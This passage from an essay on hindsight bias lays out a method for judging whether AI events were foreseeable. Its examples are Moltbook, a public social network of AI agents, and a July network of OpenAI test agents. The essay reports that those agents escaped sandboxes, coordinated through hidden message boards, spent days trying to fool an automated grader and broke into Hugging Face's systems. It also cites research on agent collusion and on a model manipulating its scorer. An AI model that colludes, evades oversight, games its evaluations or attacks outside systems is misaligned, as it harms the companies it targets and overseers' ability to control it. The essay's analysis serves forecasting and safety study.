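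After an AI accident, the company responsible has a motive to call it unforeseeable, while commentators have a motive to call it obvious. Either claim needs evidence of what people knew and said at the time. Fischhoff's students gave a 0% chance to some events that then took place during Nixon's trips. They couldn't have known which of their "impossible" events would occur, but they had a poor excuse for ruling them all out, because events of that kind happened one time in ten.

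Other people's earlier forecasts are a useful check on the claim that nobody saw an event coming. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025, but traders on a play-money market had put the chance many times higher, so the superforecasters could hardly make that claim. Agreement among forecasters would not prove that an event was unforeseeable, because they may all have ignored the same evidence.

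### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies.

The most promising way to reduce hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. In one experiment, doctors read about a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason for each of the possible diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, although it did not disappear. Roese and Vohs call this approach consistently effective, which is hard to reconcile with the average result from Guilbault and colleagues. That average may have combined effective methods with useless ones, such as warnings.

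Someone studying the July attack could ask how the week might have ended without a break-in. The agents might not have found working credentials on the internet, or the agents at the centre of the group might have stopped two days earlier. Roese and Vohs recommend considering only two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more may decide that the real outcome was bound to happen.

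It also matters which alternative we consider. If we say only that the attack would not have happened if staff had stopped the test in June, we settle on a simple cause and someone to blame. Roese and Vohs report that such thoughts can make hindsight bias worse.

Writing forecasts down protects against misremembering them only if people look at what they wrote. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts before Nixon's trips what they would have predicted. These students showed about as much bias as those who had written down their predictions a few weeks or months earlier, so recording a forecast had not noticeably improved people's memory of what they used to think.

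Even rereading a saved forecast corrects only the first of the three levels. A forecaster can look up the 10% she wrote down and still insist that the event was inevitable, or that she really knew better. Scientists use a similar safeguard called preregistration, in which they publish their predictions before they collect data. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes a 2026 paper in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues argue that researchers have taken for granted both that they show hindsight bias about their own predictions and that they need preregistration to prevent it.

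Expertise doesn't reliably protect against hindsight bias either. According to Roese and Vohs, the 1991 analysis found less bias among experts, but the 2004 analysis, which defined experts more strictly, found no difference. They think experts do better only in fields with frequent and clear feedback, such as weather forecasting. People who forecast AI can get such feedback on benchmark scores, but almost none on events like the attack on Hugging Face.

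It also helps to judge an event soon after it happens, because the bias grows over time. Roese and Vohs suggest that judgements may be most accurate a few hours after an event, when emotions have cooled but memories are still detailed. For an older event, Fischhoff thinks it might help to reconstruct how things looked at the time. With Moltbook, that would mean reading what people wrote about AI agents before the site opened, instead of relying on what they now say they expected.

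## How to test whether a step was foreseeable

Old writings about AI agents don't settle by themselves whether Moltbook was foreseeable. Somebody has to decide how close a match must be and what to do about predictions that came to nothing. It is best to make these decisions in a fixed order, as far as possible before looking at the predictions:

1. Fix a date, and use only what was public by then.
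2. Describe the event at a chosen level of detail.
3. Ask separately whether it would happen, when, and in what form.
4. Collect predictions written before the date.
5. Take a starting probability from a reference class, a set of similar past cases.
6. List comparable events that could have happened but didn't.
7. Score the predictions against the whole list.

An event was foreseeable if the evidence available on the chosen date justified giving it a substantial probability, which we will take to be at least 20%. Any threshold is arbitrary, but setting it in advance stops us from adjusting it to fit the verdict we want.

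### Fixing the date

For Moltbook, a natural date is 31 December 2025, about four weeks before the site opened. OpenClaw had just come out, and coding agents had recently improved. For the network of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, we can use 30 June 2026, a week before the agents built their second message board. By then the public knew from METR's May study that agents sometimes escaped from their sandboxes, but only people at OpenAI knew about the first board. The verdict for the same date can therefore differ between outsiders and insiders.

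Evidence that became public after the step doesn't count, even if it concerns something that happened before it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes another case in which agents made their own communication channel. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German message board while retrieving information from the web. This is useful evidence for forecasting the next such network, but Clark's newsletter is from 7 September, so it can't show that the public should have expected the July attack.

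### Choosing the level of detail

Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster gave a 40% chance that a large public network of AI agents would open within a year. If one opened, she thought it had a 30% chance of going viral. If it went viral, she thought there was a 5% chance that its agents would found a religion. These figures are only illustrative. The chance of the full story is

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

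A forecaster could honestly say afterwards that she had given Moltbook a 40% chance or a 0.6% chance, depending on whether "Moltbook" means the network or the whole story. Any event is unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail. People who want to call an event unforeseeable tend to add details, while those who want to call it obvious tend to describe it briefly.

Real forecasts are also much lower when several things must all go right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecasting system that gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, citing a chain of difficult requirements that would all have to be met.

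Having many alternatives, by contrast, raises the chance that at least one will happen. The agents might have done many strange things besides founding a religion, such as going on strike or electing a king. If there were 20 such possibilities, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A forecaster could therefore have been fairly confident that a viral network would do something strange, without being able to say what.

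The timing of a step needs its own forecast. If a step has a 40% chance of happening within a year, spread evenly, the chance that it happens in January is only about 4% (1 − 0.6^(1/12)). Even if the yearly rate is right and stays constant, the step will take more than 16 months about half the time. Moltbook's opening date depended partly on when Matt Schlicht happened to buy a small computer and try OpenClaw, which no trend could have revealed.

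### Writing a question with a clear answer

A question is hard to score if people can't agree on what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* asked readers for questions about 2026. It rejected "Will Congress do a good job?" in favor of asking whether Congress's approval rating would be above 40% on a particular day, according to a named tracker.

Moltbook shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Whether 100,000 AI agents joined a public network depends on what we count. The answer is yes if we count the 1.5 million accounts registered in the first week or the roughly 124,000 active in the busiest week, but no if we count the 17,000 or so people who owned those accounts. A question about posts by AI would also need a way to identify them, because Astral Codex Ten found that human-written posts were a big problem on the site. Soon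 after the launch, a betting market put the chance that a Moltbook agent would sue a person by the end of February at 64%, although some people thought it had already happened.

A better question is whether, in some week of 2026, at least 10,000 AI agents belonging to at least 1,000 people would post on the same public site. But Chirper had more than 65,000 AI accounts by 2025, so something similar may already have happened. A second question should add the condition that the agents also do other work for their owners, which was the main new feature of Moltbook.

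### What people had predicted

After Moltbook opened, a LessWrong user started a thread, *Predictions of moltbook, crustafarians, and SOUL.md*, asking for the best earlier predictions of a social network for bots with its own religion. The user invited papers, scenarios and prediction-market forecasts. Readers named a science-fiction story and two papers.

The story was Charles Stross's "Lobsters", which came out in *Asimov's Science Fiction* in 2001 and later became the first chapter of his novel *Accelerando*. According to Writing Atlas' *Lobsters*, a rogue AI made of hijacked lobster brains begs the hero to help it escape. A participant in the thread had asked Claude to find a close match for Moltbook. Claude chose "Lobsters", citing the lobsters, the hero's software agents and the spambots that compete for his attention.

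A search like this is almost bound to succeed, because there are decades of science fiction to choose from and the searcher knows what to look for. Readers from before the event are a better guide to what a story predicted. *Lobsters by Charles Stross* (Finney, 2002), posted to a mailing list in May 2002, mentions the uploaded lobsters, a galaxy made mostly of thinking matter, and the danger of one's senses crashing under a flood of web traffic, but not a place where AI assistants meet. Stross deserves some credit for imagining personal software agents. The lobsters are probably a coincidence, since Moltbook's lobsters seem to come from OpenClaw's original name, Clawdbot.

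Hammond, Chan and colleagues came much closer in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025). They expected large populations of agents to enter "familiar social settings" as personal assistants. They warned that attackers could use an agent to obtain its owner's private information, which became one of the main dangers on Moltbook. They also cited a small precedent from 2023, when bots meant to improve discussions in an online forum began talking among themselves and sidelined the people.

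Other passages are closer to the July attack. Hammond and colleagues wrote that agents would become better at colluding and at dividing up tasks to evade defences. They also described an experiment in which a language model wrote film reviews and tried to get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, and never when told it was human. OpenAI's agents similarly spent days trying to fool an automated grader. But the researchers had first trained the film-review model on documents about such tricks, so their experiment doesn't show that a model would invent them.

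Hammond and colleagues gave no date or probability for these warnings. They called the discussion of new goals and abilities in groups of advanced agents "necessarily quite speculative", and knew of no example that posed an obvious risk. Their overview lists 33 kinds of problem, from military conflict to chaotic feedback. A list that long probably includes something resembling almost any incident involving several agents, which makes it a useful checklist but weaker evidence of foresight.

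In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) predicted that, unless something changed, a vast economy of AI agents would emerge by accident and mix freely with the human one. In one example, two people's assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation, and one pays the other to give way. The researchers correctly expected assistants with different owners to meet without anyone planning the whole system. They expected the agents to trade, but agents on Moltbook mostly posted. In the opening sections, where they set out this vision, they don't describe a social network or a religion, or say when the economy would appear.

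The scenario *AI 2027* is closer to the July attack than to Moltbook. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the scenario's bad branch, in which AIs stop reasoning in English and send each other "neuralese", the numbers that represent their thoughts internally. OpenAI's agents also communicated inside an AI company, but they left notes that people could read. The scenario was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, which produced one detailed path rather than probabilities for events outside it.

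The LessWrong thread yielded no prediction market or survey about a society of agents, and the nearest questions on the forecasting site Metaculus were about other topics. *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had only two forecasters, whose combined median was November 2026. *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people* (2024) asked how many digital people there would be five years after human-level AI. The combined middle range of its 25 forecasters was about 3,500 to 333 million.

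If nobody asked about agent societies, it is hard to believe that everyone saw one coming. But the lack of a question doesn't show that forecasters would have thought one unlikely. A good forecaster might have immediately said "40%" if asked.

### Unsurprised, but with no prediction to show for it

The person who had searched with Claude's help hadn't been surprised by the general course of events on Moltbook, so he assumed that somebody must have predicted it. He was then surprised to find no written prediction that matched the events as closely as he had expected.

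Hindsight bias may explain part of this, but a simpler explanation is that people can be unsurprised by an outcome they would have given a very low probability, if it belongs to a broad class they expected. Suppose he would have been equally unsurprised by any of 50 different versions of an agent network, only one of which could happen. He can't have given them more than 2% each on average.

Another participant was also not greatly surprised by the site's general character. But when he analysed the posts, he found that more than half discussed self-improvement, which was more than he had expected. He might never have noticed this surprise without counting. So even an accurate memory of being unsurprised is poor evidence that someone expected the details.

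### Finding a starting probability

A reference class can supply a probability when nobody wrote one down. For Moltbook, we can count public sites where AI programs post to one another. SubSimulatorGPT2 opened in 2019 and Chirper in 2023. If such sites appear at random but at a steady average rate, then

chance of at least one in a year = 1 − e^(−average number per year).

| Reference class | Sites | Years of record | Chance of another within a year |
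|---|---|---|---|
| Any public site for AI programs, 2019–2025 | 2 | 7 | 25% |
| Those with at least 10,000 agents, 2019–2025 | 1 | 7 | 13% |
| Those with at least 10,000 agents, 2023–2025 | 1 | 3 | 28% |

Each row is defensible. Convincing chatbots have been widely available only since about 2023, which favours the last row, but starting the count in the year of the only success makes the rate look high. The list may also leave out obscure sites, which would make all three figures too low. By the end of 2025, agents were much more useful than when Chirper opened, so raising the estimate to 30–40% would have been reasonable.

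The public alarm over Moltbook also had a precedent. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes the fuss over Facebook bots that had supposedly built a secret language. A forecaster who knew this story could have expected similar headlines. But SubSimulatorGPT2 and Chirper seem to have caused much less excitement, so the headlines were far from certain.

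The July attack had no known precedent. One traditional way to estimate the chance of such an event is Laplace's rule of succession. If something hasn't happened in n years, the rule gives it a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) in the next year. The rule assumes that, before seeing any evidence, we thought every possible yearly chance equally likely. If agents capable of such an attack had existed for three years without one, the chance of an attack in the next year would be one in five.

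That would meet our bar, but the rule gives the same 20% to anything else agents might have done in those three years and didn't, such as crashing a stock market, shutting down a power grid or taking over a bank. Hardly anyone would give each of these a 20% chance, and a forecaster who did would be wrong about most of them. Three years without an attack is weak evidence that attacks are rare, and it gives no reason to expect one.

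### Scoring hits and misses together

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. One is the Brier score, mentioned earlier, on which lower is better. For a question with a yes-or-no answer,

Brier score = (p − y)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores zero, and worse forecasts score further below zero. The score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Someone who gave an event a 1% chance scores −4.6 if it happens, and someone who gave it no chance scores minus infinity.

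Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If an event has a 40% chance, a forecaster who says 40% will average −0.67 on the logarithmic rule, while one who says 90% will average −1.42.

Suppose two forecasters each consider eleven things that AI agents might do in the next year, including opening a public network, crashing a market and spreading a hostile message through thousands of personal assistants. One forecaster gives each event a 40% chance, and the other gives each 5%. During the year, agents open a public network but do none of the other ten things.

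| | Gave each event 40% | Gave each event 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the event that happened | −0.9 | −3.0 |
| Total for the ten that didn't | −5.1 | −0.5 |
| Overall | −6.0 | −3.5 |

The second forecaster did clearly better over the whole list, although the first did much better on the network and, judged on that alone, seems to have predicted it. The first expected between four and five of the events to happen, while the second expected about 0.5, which was much closer to the actual number. The second also had the better total Brier score, 0.93 against 1.96, where lower is better.

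The result depends heavily on the list, though. With four or fewer non-events, the first forecaster would still be ahead. If two of the eleven events had happened, the forecasters would have had nearly equal scores, about −6.4 and −6.5. Anyone who chooses the list after the fact can therefore largely determine which forecaster wins.

The best protection is to take the list from something written before the event. The 33 problems that Hammond and colleagues list would be a good starting point, once somebody turned them into questions with clear answers. For a commentator who claims to have predicted Moltbook, the list should include all of that person's other warnings from the same period. People forget their warnings that turned out wrong, so we can't rely on the commentator to supply the list.

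A long list can also look more informative than it is, because its events may depend on the same thing. For example, several may happen if agents turn out to cooperate easily, and none may happen otherwise. We might then learn little more about a forecaster from eleven outcomes than from two or three independent ones.

### Asking a language model to forecast the past

We could try to fill the gaps in the record by asking a language model to estimate, as if it were December 2025, the chance of a public network of agents. But if its training text includes 2026, its estimate may draw on what happened that year, and instructing it to ignore that information doesn't work well.

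In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions were settled before any model's training data ended, and the rest after all the models' data ended. They told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap.

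DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last quarter of 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended just before it. On questions from that quarter, DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better). On later questions, whose outcomes were in neither model's training data, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain DeepSeek's earlier advantage, which probably came from having the outcomes in its training data.

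A model's explanation is a poor guide to whether it used later knowledge. Almost 99% of the explanations from models trained for reasoning contained no sign of later knowledge, yet these models had larger gaps than the others. The instruction to forget closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitical ones. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. If so, Moltbook would be a particularly bad subject for this kind of test.

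A model can also gain hindsight without memorizing the outcome itself. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that training text includes accounts written after events, so a model may learn that a certain loan announcement came before a sharp rise in the share price. Similarly, a model trained on articles from 2026 could learn that Moltbook followed OpenClaw.

A model whose training data ended before the event has no information about the outcome unless it searches the web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions with known answers. Information from after the cutoff date got through often enough to substantially improve the forecasts. The study recommends using frozen copies of web pages with reliable dates.

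By contrast, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) concluded that leaks had made no material difference. It flagged search results that seemed to contain information from after the forecast date, then treated the forecast as 50% on every question with at least five flags. This is good evidence that a careful system can limit leaks, but the test can't correct for leaks that weren't flagged.

The wording of a test question can reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that questions written after an event tend to be too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. A model given the question "Will AI agents found a lobster religion by February 2026?" can guess that they did. The choice of deadline can also bias the test. In 2026, a question about whether something will happen by 2030 may already be settled as yes, but it usually can't be settled as no until the deadline.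 A test that includes only settled questions will therefore contain too many events that happened.

Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on text from before the event. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) says that such models give a conservative lower bound on how accurate a forecast could have been. A stronger model with the same information might do better, so a poor forecast from one of these models doesn't show that the event was unforeseeable.

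The models still need to be checked for leaks of later information. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could name American presidents. They named most of those elected before their training data ended, but none first elected afterwards. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) ran its check with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It notes that a model's failure to recall later events is reassuring only if it can recall earlier ones, because a model with no historical information would also pass.

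For Moltbook, a fair test would use a model trained before 2026 and an archive of web pages from before that year. Someone who had read only the archive should write the questions, which should cover many possible events. A person who has never heard of Moltbook may be harder to find if they also need to understand AI agents.

### Moltbook and the July network, graded

The grades below use the 20% bar and what the public could have known on the two dates. The probabilities behind them are judgements, because nobody recorded a forecast precise enough to score.

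| Level of detail | Moltbook, on 31 December 2025 | July network, on 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of event, within a year | A large public site for AI agents: foreseeable | Agents under test break into an outside company's systems: foreseeable |
| Main new feature | Agents with real work and thousands of owners: borderline | Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organize themselves: not foreseeable |
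| Timing | Late January: not foreseeable | July: not foreseeable |
| Particular form | A lobster religion: not foreseeable | A search for clues about a grader that didn't exist: not foreseeable |

A large site for agents deserved a probability of 30% to 40%, mainly because similar sites had existed before. The use of working assistants is harder to judge. Hammond and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues both expected assistants with different owners to interact, but no public network of this kind had existed. A probability of 10% to 25% seems reasonable, and that range could fall on either side of the bar. Ball was right to find Moltbook unsurprising if he meant the kind of site it was, and Tabarrok was also right that very few people had predicted it, if he meant a written forecast of its details.

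The break-in alone was foreseeable from outside OpenAI. Agents were already good at hacking, METR had documented sandbox escapes, and companies were testing persistent models on real software weaknesses.

The self-organized group was much harder to foresee. Researchers had described how agents might collude, but the best public example of a large agent network was Moltbook, where agents rarely answered each other. A forecast of about 5% for the following year would have been reasonable. Even Cotra, who knew that a break-in had happened, first assumed the agents had escaped separately.

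OpenAI should be judged more strictly, because it knew how it had trained the research model and its staff had already come across the message board twice. It should therefore have put the chance of further cooperation between agents far above 20%, and the chance of a serious joint attack probably at 20% or more. Even the choice of Hugging Face should have surprised OpenAI less than it did outsiders, given what agents had already done there in May. OpenAI had this evidence, though perhaps no one person there had all of it.
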